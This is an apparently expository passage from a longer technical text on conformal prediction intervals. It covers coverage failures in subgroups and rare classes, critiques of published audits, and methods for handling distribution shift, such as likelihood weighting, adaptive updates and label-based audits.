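The confidence interval for each of the four clinical groups includes 90 per cent, so no single group shows that the shared band undercovers. The evidence for undercoverage is the average shortfall of 6.1 points across the nine clinical groups in the two cohorts. That average is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval comes from resampling groups that overlap. Many of the same patients have severe symptoms, a low test score and a diagnosis. The shortfall also varies. With the flow model in ADNI, the five clinical groups were only 2.8 points short on average at the 90 per cent level, so the other model and cohort must account for much of the 6.1.

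The average shortfall across the demographic groups (sex, age, education and race) was zero, with a confidence interval from −1.9 to 1.7 points, but high coverage in some groups offset low coverage in others. Zhong and colleagues found that coverage fell about five points short of 90 per cent for people aged 80 or over and up to nine points short for people with at most 12 years of education. In OASIS-3, where the groups are larger, the flow model's shared band covered 84.8 per cent of 145 visits by the oldest participants and 85.8 per cent of 226 visits by the least educated. These shortfalls are about as well established as those of the small clinical groups in ADNI.

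### Heavy tails and rare groups

Zhong and colleagues trace the undercoverage to two mechanisms. They call the first tail-heaviness, meaning that large errors are more common in the group than in the population, so the shared band is too narrow for the group. Across 90 larger groups, coverage fell as the width a group needed rose relative to the shared width, with a correlation of −0.83. A strong correlation is almost guaranteed, because a group falls below target exactly when it needs more than the shared width. Another result is more informative. When the researchers enlarged the calibration set without separating the groups, coverage of APOE4 carriers fell from 88.9 to 86.2 per cent, so a shortage of data wasn't the cause.

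The second mechanism is rarity, which affects bands calibrated within groups. Where a group had too few calibration cases for a finite band, Zhong and colleagues used its largest score anyway, because they considered an infinite band useless at the bedside. With a 95 per cent target, coverage was 58 per cent for patients with two copies of APOE4 (confidence interval 51 to 78), 67 per cent for those with low test scores (54 to 84) and 72 per cent for those with severe symptoms (60 to 84). All three confidence intervals are far below the target, so the audit's strongest evidence of failure comes from calibration within groups, an attempted remedy, when it was applied to too few patients. The small-group formula k/(n + 1) predicted coverage with an average error of 0.2 percentage points over 1,346 combinations of group, fold and follow-up time.

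A higher nominal level makes a group's rarity a bigger problem, because calibration requires more cases, and makes heavy tails less visible, because the shared band widens. In ADNI with the flow model, the shared band was more than a percentage point below nominal coverage for five of the nine groups at the 90 per cent level, but for only one at 95 per cent. The group-wise bands were short for six groups at 90 per cent and for all nine at 95 per cent.

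The repair has three steps:

1. Calibrate each group separately, so that groups with large errors get wider bands.
2. Add calibration scores from the other folds of the data, each computed by a model that didn't train on that subject. This raises the average number of calibration visits per group and follow-up time from about 17 to about 78.
3. If a group's band is still narrower than the shared band, use the shared one.

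For patients with severe symptoms, the first step gave 77.5 per cent coverage and the second raised it to 90.0 per cent, with bands 2.1 times the shared width. Across all audited groups, the repaired bands reached the target in 91 per cent of cases, at a median of 1.2 times the shared width. The method of Gibbs and colleagues, which fits a threshold to the groups by quantile regression, gave nearly the same coverage, but its bands were often wider for the clinical groups. With the flow model at the 95 per cent level, for example, they were 1.68 times the shared width, compared with 1.42 for the repaired bands.

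Because step 2 combines scores from different models, the marginal guarantee for the repaired bands is only about 1 − 2α, or 80 per cent when the target is 90. Their good coverage was measured on these two cohorts. A larger sample would reduce the need for pooling. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues, 2025), which calibrated bands separately by sex, race, diagnosis, education and APOE4 status, had 2,200 subjects.

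Combinations of risk factors remain difficult even after pooling. Among APOE4 carriers with severe symptoms, the shared 90 per cent band covered 14 of 22 visits (64 per cent, confidence interval 41 to 83 per cent). Calibrating by one of the two attributes raised this to 16 visits. The full repair raised it to 19, with a band 2.2 times as wide as the shared one. This combination had about 12 calibration visits, so the width depends on the one or two largest errors.

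### Rare classes in molecular screening

Chemists who screen molecules usually look for a rare class, such as toxic compounds. In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026) measured coverage by true class on four public two-class data sets. They trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, on half of each data set, calibrated it on a quarter and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for ten random splits, with a target coverage of 90 per cent.

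| Data set and rarer class | Compounds | Share in rarer class | Coverage, one threshold | Lowest possible | Coverage, threshold per class | Average set size, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE: inhibits an enzyme | 1,513 | 46 per cent | 89.4 per cent | 78 per cent | 89.3 per cent | 1.23, 1.23 |
| BBBP: doesn't enter the brain | 2,039 | 23 per cent | 64.8 per cent | 57 per cent | 90.3 per cent | 1.05, 1.26 |
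| Tox21: triggers a stress response | 5,825 | 16 per cent | 38.9 per cent | 38 per cent | 89.4 per cent | 1.12, 1.49 |
| ClinTox: failed trials for toxicity | 1,480 | 8 per cent | 4.2 per cent | 0 per cent | 94.6 per cent | 0.99, 1.75 |

The "lowest possible" column is calculated from the α/π bound, assuming overall coverage of exactly 90 per cent. On Tox21, coverage of the rarer class was within one percentage point of that minimum, so nearly every miss was an active compound. On ClinTox, labelling every compound "non-toxic" is right 92 per cent of the time, which meets the 90 per cent target without identifying any toxic compounds. The 4.2 per cent coverage of toxic compounds on ClinTox is imprecise because each test set has only about 28 of them, but any plausible correction leaves it far below the target.

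Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov explain the pattern with an identity in which the rarer class's shortfall equals the more common class's surplus times the ratio of their sizes. On BBBP, a surplus of 8.1 points and a ratio of 3.26 give a shortfall of 26.4 points, close to the measured 25.2. The identity cannot be used to forecast the shortfall, because the surplus is known only after someone has measured coverage by class.

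The result doesn't depend much on the model. On BBBP, a neural network that reads the molecule as a graph covered 63.3 per cent of the rarer class, and one trained on millions of written molecular formulas covered 72.4 per cent. The random forest with a cumulative threshold on the probabilities covered 74.6 per cent. With a separate threshold for each class, all of them came within about a percentage point of 90 per cent.

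Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found the same failure in 15 data sets from finance, medicine, industry and other fields. They combined seven classifiers, three ways of adjusting the predicted probabilities and ten random seeds. At the 90 per cent level, average coverage of the rarer class was 30.5 per cent with one shared threshold and 92.2 per cent with a separate threshold for each class. The worst case was a data set of 76,000 truck records, of which 1.7 per cent were failures of the air-pressure system. With gradient-boosted trees, separate thresholds raised coverage of these failures from 0.8 to 89.8 per cent. For credit-card defaults, which made up 22 per cent of 30,000 clients, coverage rose from 57.7 to 90.3 per cent.

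### Failure by class and failure by feature

An engineer who knows that coverage is poor for strong steels can give those steels wider intervals, but a chemist can't do the same for toxic compounds, because the purpose of the screening is to find out which compounds are toxic.

Coverage by feature measures how often the set is right for compounds with similar features. Coverage by class measures, for example, how often the sets for toxic compounds include "toxic", which resembles the sensitivity of a medical test. Sets can meet the coverage target for every chemical structure and still miss every toxic compound, just as the set "response" was wrong for every patient who didn't respond to the drug.

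The repairs differ for the same reason. Group-wise calibration by feature can move width from easy cases to hard ones. Class-wise calibration has to add the rare label to the set for any compound that might belong to the rare class, including many that don't. If a compound's structure were unrelated to its toxicity, including each label at random nine times in ten would give 90 per cent coverage for both classes, with an average of 1.8 labels per set. The repaired ClinTox sets met the coverage target but averaged 1.75 labels, so at least three quarters of them listed both labels and ruled nothing out. On BBBP, where structure is more informative, at least a quarter of the sets listed both labels.

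Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal measured this drawback as the abstention rate, the share of cases in which the prediction set doesn't contain exactly one label and a person has to decide. The rate rose from 12.5 to 38.3 per cent. A version of their method that also accounts for some errors being worse than others reached 97.7 per cent coverage of the rarer class, but abstained in 71.9 per cent of cases.

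Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov also looked for structures behind the confident errors on BBBP. Of 13 test compounds that don't enter the brain and have a plain benzene ring as their core, nine received only the wrong label. This count comes from one split. It also leaves out the benzene compounds that do enter the brain, so it doesn't give the coverage for benzene compounds as a group, which is the figure a chemist could use before knowing whether a compound enters the brain.

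### Small gaps and doubtful ones

Some audits found that coverage differed little between subgroups. *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (Felizzi, 2026) used records of 1,381 adults from a US population survey to predict three blood markers from physical activity, diet and other characteristics. With the tabular foundation model TabPFN and a 90 per cent coverage target, the intervals for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, contained at least 90 per cent of the measured values for each sex and each racial or ethnic group.

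For HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, coverage was 71.9 per cent among Mexican American participants and at least 87 per cent in the other groups. Mexican Americans made up a fifth of the sample, so the intervals covered about 41 of 57 people, with a confidence interval for coverage of 58 to 83 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain the low coverage, even allowing for the 21 combinations of group and marker. But the result comes from a single split of the data and needs repeating.

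For the third marker, triglycerides, coverage was below the target in every group and was 81.9 per cent overall. Felizzi links this to the model's poor predictions, but a poor model that is properly calibrated produces wide intervals, not low coverage. The shortfall is about three times the standard deviation expected from random sampling of calibration and test sets of this size, so an error in the procedure is a serious possibility.

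*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger subgroup coverage gap on one medical dataset than on another. On chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR database, ordinary calibration had 90.3 per cent coverage overall, and groups defined by combinations of patient attributes differed from the 90 per cent target by an average of only 1.2 points. On 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, grouped by sex, age and body site, the average difference was 7.3 points. Part of that difference may be due to chance, since combining three attributes produces small groups.

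The largest gap in their main comparison, an average difference of 27.1 points, comes from hospital admissions in the MIMIC-IV database, grouped by race, sex and type of insurance. There are good reasons to doubt it. Overall coverage had a standard deviation of 10.6 points between runs, as one would expect with about eight calibration cases, while their own method varied by less than 0.1 points on the same data. They also report exactly the same coverage and standard deviation for a sample of 5,000 admissions as for the full data. The gap also looks too large for these groups. If two groups are equally large and average coverage is 90.8 per cent, the average difference can't exceed about 17 points, however much the runs vary. Sex divides patients roughly in half, so the rest would have to come from much smaller groups or from an error.

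Grouping by the size of the prediction set can exaggerate unevenness too. In *High Performance, Low Reliability*, De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of the worst-covered size group in each of 112 tabular data sets. At a 90 per cent target, this coverage averaged between 49 and 64 per cent, depending on the model. The most accurate models had the lowest averages, and the researchers interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and reliability.

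Two features of the measure could produce the same pattern. First, the lowest of several noisy figures is low by chance, especially when few cases have a given set size. Second, a model whose first choice is right more than 90 per cent of the time has to return some empty sets to bring coverage down to 90 per cent. Empty sets have zero coverage by definition, and De Melo Costa and colleagues' formula doesn't exclude them. Reporting the number of cases in each size group, with empty sets listed separately, would show how much of the trade-off is real.

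### Which data sets researchers audit

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal chose their 15 data sets because the classes were unbalanced. In nine of them, the rarer class makes up less than a tenth of the cases, so always predicting the more common class is enough to meet a 90 per cent target. Their average of 30.5 per cent therefore applies to data sets selected this way and can't be used to estimate how often a screening programme or a bank would encounter the problem. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov also chose their four data sets to span a wide range of imbalance.

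Archived data also omit some people. Felizzi could use only participants who had fasted before giving blood, which excluded members of minority groups more often than others. The Alzheimer's audit can check a forecast only if the patient returned for the later visit, and patients who worsened quickly may have been less likely to return.

A random split also gives the test set the same mixture of cases as the calibration set, regardless of how people would use the intervals. A designer who needs a strong steel would work mostly in the band where constant-width intervals had 75.8 per cent coverage, and would look there for the steels with the highest predicted strength. The archive doesn't record such choices, so the audit can't estimate coverage for the steels that designers would use.

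## When deployment data differ from calibration data

Suppose the clinic with 900 routine and 100 high-risk patients opens a second site, where 40 per cent of patients are high-risk. The intervals still cover the outcomes of 94 per cent of routine patients and 54 per cent of high-risk patients at the new site. Overall coverage there is 0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 54 = 78 per cent, down from 90 per cent at the first site, because a larger share of the patients are high-risk.

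Distribution shift is a difference between the population that supplied the calibration data and the population the system is used on. Sometimes the system itself causes the shift by influencing which cases arrive, but this section covers shifts with outside causes.

### What can change

| What changes | What stays the same | Example | What keeps coverage at 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of features ("covariate shift") | How outcomes depend on features | More high-risk patients | Calibration within risk groups, or weighting |
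| Class frequencies ("label shift") | The features of cases within each class | More compounds that don't enter the brain | A separate threshold for each class |
| Link between features and outcome | Possibly all the features | A new formulation of the drug has a stronger effect | Outcomes from the new population |

Calibrating each group separately would have protected the clinic's coverage from the change in patient mix. With half-widths of about 8 and 20.5 mmHg, both groups have 90 per cent coverage, and so does any mixture of them. The method of Gibbs and colleagues gives the same protection when groups overlap.

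A change in class frequencies affects overall coverage in the same way as a change in group frequencies. In the molecular screening described earlier, one shared threshold covered 64.8 per cent of the compounds that don't enter the brain and about 98 per cent of those that do. If the share of compounds that don't enter rose from 23 to 50 per cent, overall coverage would fall from 90 to about 81 per cent. A separate threshold for each class would keep it near 90 per cent. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) checked this in a controlled experiment that changed only the class frequencies, and coverage stayed close to the nominal level in every class.

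Neither remedy helps when the link changes. Suppose a new formulation lowers everyone's blood pressure by 5 mmHg more than the model predicts. With the usual normal errors and a half-width of 9.2 mmHg, overall coverage at the original site falls to 77 per cent, even though the patients are the same. Coverage of the group-wise intervals is 74 per cent.

The kind of shift also depends on what the clinic records. If it doesn't record who is high-risk, patients with the same recorded profile have larger errors at the new site, so a change in the mix of patients becomes a shift in how outcomes relate to the recorded profile.

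### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound that holds for all three kinds of shift. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For n calibration cases and one new case, split conformal prediction has a coverage of at least

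1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) × sum over i of d(R, Rⁱ).

Here R is the list of all n + 1 scores, Rⁱ is the same list with calibration case i and the new case swapped, and d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. Under exchangeability, a swap doesn't change the list's distribution, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If cases are independent and the new case's score distribution is at total variation distance t from that of the calibration scores, each distance d is at most 2t − t².

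At the clinic's second site, t is 0.127 under the normal model, so the bound allows a coverage loss of 24 percentage points, twice the actual loss of 12. When all the calibration cases come from one population, a more direct argument gives a nearly exact bound. Once the interval is fixed, "the score is at most 9.2" is a single event, so its probability can differ between the two sites by at most t, or 12.7 points.

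The bound depends on the distance between the distributions of scores rather than of the raw data. The distance between the two sites' patient populations is 0.3, because their shares of high-risk patients differ by 30 percentage points. But routine and high-risk patients often have errors of similar size, so the distance between the scores is less than 0.15. If the new patients differ only in something unrelated to the model's errors, such as their postcode, the raw distance can be close to 1 while coverage stays the same.

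Barber and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether a shift will lower or raise coverage. The intervals cover too little if errors grow and too much if they shrink, as they would at a site with no high-risk patients, where coverage would be 94 per cent. The bound is also of limited practical use as a forecast, because estimating the distance between the scores requires outcomes from the new population, and a clinic that has those can count its misses directly.

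### Weighting the calibration cases

When only the feature mix changes, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore overall coverage without any outcomes from the new population. Each calibration patient gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio, which is how common her profile is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one. The steps are:

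1. Compute the weight w(x) of each calibration patient and of the new patient.
2. Sort the calibration scores, and place the new patient's own weight at infinity, since her score is unknown.
3. Take the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90 per cent of the total.

At the second site, a high-risk patient has a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and a routine patient has a weight of 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. With 1,000 calibration patients in the old proportions, weighting increases the half-width from 9.2 to about 14.5 mmHg and returns overall coverage to 90 per cent. The gap between the groups remains, with coverage of 99.7 per cent for routine patients but still only about 75 per cent for high-risk ones.

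Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with five features and a linear model. They created the shift themselves by resampling the test cases so that some feature values became more common, and averaged over 5,000 random splits:

| Test cases and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary intervals | 90.2 per cent |
| Shift, ordinary intervals | 82.2 per cent |
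| Shift, true weights | 90.8 per cent |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0 per cent |

To estimate the weights, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish new cases from calibration cases by their features alone. If the classifier gives a case a probability p of being new, its weight is p/(1 − p). Logistic regression and a random forest both gave 91.0 per cent coverage. The conditions were favourable, because there were only five features, the relationship between features and outcome was unchanged by construction, and logistic regression had exactly the right form. The random forest gave some cases a probability of 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of its intervals were much longer than those from logistic regression.

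Weighting also makes the calibration sample effectively smaller. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights). For the clinic's 1,000 patients, this gives 500. As a result, coverage varies more from one calibration sample to the next, as experiments on four data sets show in Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*. At the clinic, the standard deviation of coverage would roughly double, from 0.95 to about 1.8 percentage points. Pournaderi and Xiang also prove an upper bound on the shortfall in coverage, and this bound grows roughly in proportion to the largest weight. It is too loose to be useful for the clinic, because it allows a shortfall of 37 percentage points even when an unspecified constant is left out.

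Weighting cannot help with a kind of patient who never came to the old site, because the calibration data include no scores from such patients to give more weight to. The likelihood ratio for these patients is infinite.

### Populations that keep changing

Likelihood ratios suit a single known change, such as the opening of a second site. If the population drifts in an unknown way, recent cases are probably a better guide than old ones. Barber and colleagues propose weights fixed in advance, for example ρ for the latest case, ρ² for the one before, and so on, with ρ slightly below 1. Their version of the bound weights each distance accordingly, so old cases from a very different population weaken the bound only slightly. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary 90 per cent intervals fell far below the target for a long stretch, while the coverage of the weighted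 intervals stayed near it.

If the weights fall too quickly, the interval becomes infinite. The new case has a weight of 1, and the calibration weights add up to at most ρ/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 they total almost 99, but with ρ = 0.9 they total less than 9, and the only valid 90 per cent interval is infinite, as it is with fewer than nine equally weighted calibration cases.

A different approach is to let the misses themselves adjust the intervals. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, treat the miss rate used to compute each interval as a dial, written αₜ for case t. After each outcome they set

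αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and their choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and so widens the next interval, while a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so αₜ stays level only if the miss rate is 10 per cent.

The long-run guarantee assumes nothing about the data. If αₜ falls below 0, the method issues an infinite interval, which can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the interval is empty, it must miss, and αₜ falls. So αₜ never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Adding up all the steps then gives, for any sequence of T cases,

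abs(observed miss rate − α) ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With γ = 0.005 and a starting value of 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T, which is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and falls to one point after about 18,000.

The bound does not guarantee that the intervals are useful. Nine infinite intervals followed by an empty one, repeated for ever, have a miss rate of exactly 10 per cent. As *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes, the update depends only on the sequence of hits and misses. The method can produce such intervals itself. If γ = 10, a hit at αₜ = 0.1 raises αₜ to 1.1, so the next interval is empty and misses. The miss lowers αₜ to −7.9, and the next eight intervals are infinite. Every ten cases contain exactly one miss, and the bound is much tighter than before, at 1.09/T, but at most one interval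 in ten is informative.

Adaptive intervals work much better with a small step and a reasonable model. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over moving windows of about two years. Coverage of the adaptive intervals varied around 90 per cent by no more than chance would produce. With a fixed αₜ, coverage was far from 90 per cent for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in their main figure because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

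Coverage over a short period needs a separate argument. Gibbs and Candès gave one for slowly changing data. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) lists three assumptions behind that argument, including knowing the size of the shift, and says that none can reasonably be expected to hold in practice. The paper instead gives a bound that adapts to the size of the shift.

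All these results average coverage over time, not over kinds of case. At the clinic's second site, the adaptive method would take a few hundred patients to settle near the 14.5 mmHg half-width that weighting gives, and coverage for high-risk patients would again be about 75 per cent. The method also needs each outcome soon after the forecast, which is possible for next-day stock market forecasts but not for four-year medical ones.

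### A test at a second hospital

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports the largest loss of coverage. Five classifiers for chronic kidney disease were calibrated on 60 patients from a hospital in India, with a target coverage of 90 per cent. Coverage was between 80 and 98 per cent on 61 other patients from the same data, but between 21 and 25 per cent on patients from a Boston hospital.

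The Boston group is too small and too different to show what would happen at an ordinary second hospital. It comes from a demonstration file of 100 patients released for software development. Of the 97 usable patients, 23 (24 per cent) had the disease, compared with 62.5 per cent in the Indian data. Seven of the model's 24 features were missing for every Boston patient, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. Eniolade therefore calls the comparison a stress test rather than an external validation.

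The change in disease frequency can't explain the collapse in coverage. In the Indian test data, the random forest failed to cover two of 61 patients. Even if both were healthy, it covered 91 per cent of the healthy patients, so a higher proportion of healthy patients alone would have left its overall coverage above 90 per cent. Its coverage in Boston was 21 per cent. The logistic regression always gave a single label there and was right for 23 of 97 patients, the same number it would have got right by labelling everyone diseased.

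The models also ranked diseased patients above healthy ones about as often as random guessing would. This is odd because Eniolade defined the disease in Boston by an equation based on creatinine, a blood measurement that the models also used as an input. A likely explanation is that some inputs meant different things in the two sets of records. If so, the test shows how badly coverage can fail when a hospital connects a model to mismatched data, but gives little evidence of how far coverage falls when the records match and only the patients differ.

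You, Ou and Shi report a milder result in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. On GOSSIS, a collection of patient records from many hospitals, standard intervals reached 90 per cent coverage overall but only 82 per cent among patients with few missing values. Hospitals differ in which measurements they leave out, so coverage at a hospital with unusually complete records could be below 90 per cent.

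### From photographs to drawings

Image collections allow much larger tests. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) studied three families of models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each category. They calibrated 90 per cent prediction sets on 25,000 photographs in 1,000 categories, then applied them to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of the same categories.

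Overall coverage was 86 per cent for all three families, but the worst category had zero coverage. To allow for chance, Sharma and Dutta also simulated a predictor with exactly 90 per cent coverage in every category. Almost none of its categories fell below 70 per cent, whereas 10 to 12 per cent did in the real data, which is good evidence of a real failure. They also report that 41 to 44 per cent of categories fell below 90 per cent. This is much weaker evidence, because with only 50 images per category, about 38 per cent would fall below 90 per cent by chance even if true coverage were exactly 90 per cent in each.

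The shift isn't responsible for all of this unevenness. On photographs like those used for calibration, the worst category already had only about 20 per cent coverage. Calibrating each category separately raised that to between 52 and 55 per cent, but on drawings it didn't help:

| Calibration of CLIP | Overall coverage of drawings | Worst category | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, one threshold | 86.2 per cent | 0 per cent | 26.7 |
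| Photographs, threshold per category | 87.3 per cent | 0 per cent | 45.3 |
| Photographs and unlabelled drawings | 89.8 per cent | 0 per cent | 27.9 |
| Labelled drawings, threshold per category | 91.1 per cent | 75 per cent | 39.2 |

The 75 per cent in the last row is about what we would expect by chance for the worst of 1,000 properly covered categories, so it doesn't show that labelled drawings fall short.

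Setting a separate threshold for each category from photographs failed because different categories were difficult in drawings. The thresholds needed for drawings correlated only weakly with those learned from photographs (rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.20). A category's coverage on drawings correlated strongly with the model's accuracy on those drawings (about 0.7), but hardly at all with its accuracy on photographs. A stricter target would not solve the problem either. At a nominal 99.9 per cent, CLIP's worst category still had only 31 per cent coverage, with sets that listed 453 of the 1,000 categories on average. Larger models were more accurate, but the share of categories below 70 per cent coverage stayed between 10 and 13 per cent.

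Other changes in the data reduced coverage less or not at all. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, overall coverage was 87 to 89 per cent. When Sharma and Dutta calibrated on drawings and tested on the original photographs, overall coverage rose to 93 per cent, because photographs are easier for the models than drawings.

Han and colleagues found the same dependence on the type of shift in recordings of human actions and in images. Their measure for the least covered classes is the average coverage of the weakest tenth, again with a 90 per cent target:

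| Change from calibration to test data | Overall, one threshold | Weakest tenth, one threshold | Weakest tenth, threshold per class | Average set size, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, 60 actions | 88.1 per cent | 73.5 per cent | 81.0 per cent | 3.9, 4.7 |
| Different camera view, 60 actions | 92.4 per cent | 82.6 per cent | 89.7 per cent | 4.2, 5.2 |
| Different data set and sensor, 5 actions | 50.1 per cent | 0.0 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.7, 0.8 |
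| Corrupted images, 100 categories | 83.8 per cent | 56.4 per cent | 70.6 per cent | 2.6, 3.6 |
| Sketches to photographs, 345 categories | 97.2 per cent | 86.9 per cent | 78.0 per cent | 4.9, 13.9 |

Class-wise calibration on the old data helped in three cases, made no difference in one, and in the fifth made coverage worse for the weakest tenth while nearly tripling the size of the prediction sets. Overall coverage in that fifth case was 97.2 per cent, so checking only the average would have missed the problem.

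### Why unlabelled data aren't enough

Han and colleagues proved that adjusting the thresholds using only new cases without outcomes can't work in general, although such cases are usually easy to collect. Their argument compares two populations with identical features but different outcomes.

Suppose a new site has 100 younger and 100 older patients, and the model assigns "no response" to a drug a high probability for the older patients and a very low one for the younger. In one possible population, all 20 non-responders are older. In another, ten are older and ten are scattered at random among the younger patients. The site has everyone's features but no outcomes, so its data are the same in both cases, and any rule must produce the same prediction sets. To cover 90 per cent of non-responders in the second population, the rule has to include "no response" for at least 80 of the 100 younger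 patients, but those extra labels add no coverage in the first population, where every younger patient responds.

By the theorem, if the link between features and outcomes can change without restriction, any rule that covers every class in both populations must return larger sets than necessary in one of them. More unlabelled data don't help, because they only describe the features more precisely. A rule can always achieve coverage alone by including every class in its sets.

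The theorem doesn't apply if one can justify an assumption about the shift. Likelihood-ratio weighting assumes that the link between features and outcome is unchanged, and Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with the corresponding method for changed class frequencies. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) gives a lower bound on coverage without new labels by assuming that the features within each class move only a limited distance.

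Without a sound assumption to justify it, using a model's own predictions as calibration labels can reduce coverage. When Sharma and Dutta calibrated each category on drawings labelled by the model, overall coverage fell to between 61 and 71 per cent. The categories the model mislabels are the ones whose thresholds need the most correction.

### Audits with new labels

Recalibrating on 100 patients from the second site whose outcomes are known is enough to restore the 90 per cent guarantee for overall coverage, although the coverage achieved varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Guaranteeing coverage in every class requires far more patients.

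Han and colleagues propose an audit that sets a threshold for each of K classes from m labelled cases of that class in the new population. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is the smallest number for which a binomial count with m trials and success probability 1 − α reaches k with probability at most δ/(2K). All the classes then have adequate coverage at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. With too few cases the threshold is infinite, and the class appears in every set. At the 90 per cent level and with 95 per cent confidence, the minimum is:

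| Classes | Labelled cases needed per class | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 84 |
| 60 | 74 | 4,440 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 101,000 |

These totals assume that the auditor can collect each class separately. If a class makes up one case in 20, finding 42 of them takes about 840 random cases. The minimum number of labels also makes the threshold finite but not necessarily accurate. Han and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed per class grows with log K divided by the square of the permitted error in the threshold, and that no method using a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate. In their test with 60 actions, the audited sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-wise calibration with 79 labels per class, and still more than twice as large with 149.

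Calibrating on a few new labels can work worse than calibrating on many old ones. With 19 new labels per action, ordinary class-wise calibration covered the worst-covered tenth of actions 75.7 per cent of the time, and its prediction sets contained 7.0 actions on average. Thresholds from the old data reached 79.3 per cent with an average of 4.6 actions per set. Calibration on new labels matched them only at about 42 labels per action.

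Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, split a small labelled sample in half. They train a second model on one half to predict where the old classifier will be wrong, and use its forecasts to correct the old classifier's probabilities. They then calibrate on the other half, which guarantees overall coverage in the new population whatever the shift. Another version also guarantees coverage within groups defined by the forecasts, such as the cases in which the old classifier's forecast chance of being right is at most 70 per cent. This needs far fewer labels than an audit of every class, but a rare class can still have low coverage if its cases are spread over groups in which most other cases are easy to classify.

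### What monitoring can detect

A clinic that knows its coverage in each group can predict how a changed mix of patients will affect average coverage before it observes any outcomes. It counts the high-risk patients at the new site and weights each group's coverage by its share of patients, which gives the 78 per cent. To detect changes it didn't anticipate, it can train a classifier to distinguish new patients from old ones, as it would to estimate weights. If the classifier does better than chance on patients it wasn't trained on, the mix of recorded features has changed.

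Such an alarm doesn't show whether coverage has suffered, since the change may involve features unrelated to the errors. In Lee (2026), *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, eight supply-chain tasks went through the same shift during the COVID-19 pandemic but lost different amounts of coverage. As a warning sign, Lee proposes checking before deployment how much of a model's prediction rests on a single feature.

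A test that finds no shift does not prove that the intervals are safe to use either. The new formulation of the drug left every feature unchanged, yet coverage fell by 13 points. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) add in *Blind-Spot Mass* that a test can correctly find no shift while most of the risk lies in rare kinds of case that the original data hardly contained. When they grouped 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code, about 95 per cent of admissions had a code with fewer than five examples, too few to calibrate on.

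Outcomes can reveal a loss of coverage from any cause. Outcomes from about 60 patients are enough to distinguish 78 from 90 per cent coverage four times in five. If the clinic repeats an ordinary test after every new patient, it will eventually get a false alarm, so continuous monitoring calls for sequential tests, which account for repeated looks at the data. Barber and colleagues mention sequential tests that use conformal scores to detect when data stop being exchangeable. All of these tests require outcomes, so with a four-year forecast the clinic will have issued intervals for four years before it can check the first one.

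## When the prediction or the decision chooses the cases

The shifts in the previous section had outside causes, such as a second site or a new formulation, but coverage can also fall because of how people use the predictions. A clinic may act only on its most alarming forecasts. An engineer may let a model propose the designs whose performance it will then predict. A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether its forecast for that applicant was right. In all three cases, an ordinary test can show 90 per cent coverage even though coverage is much lower for the predictions that matter.

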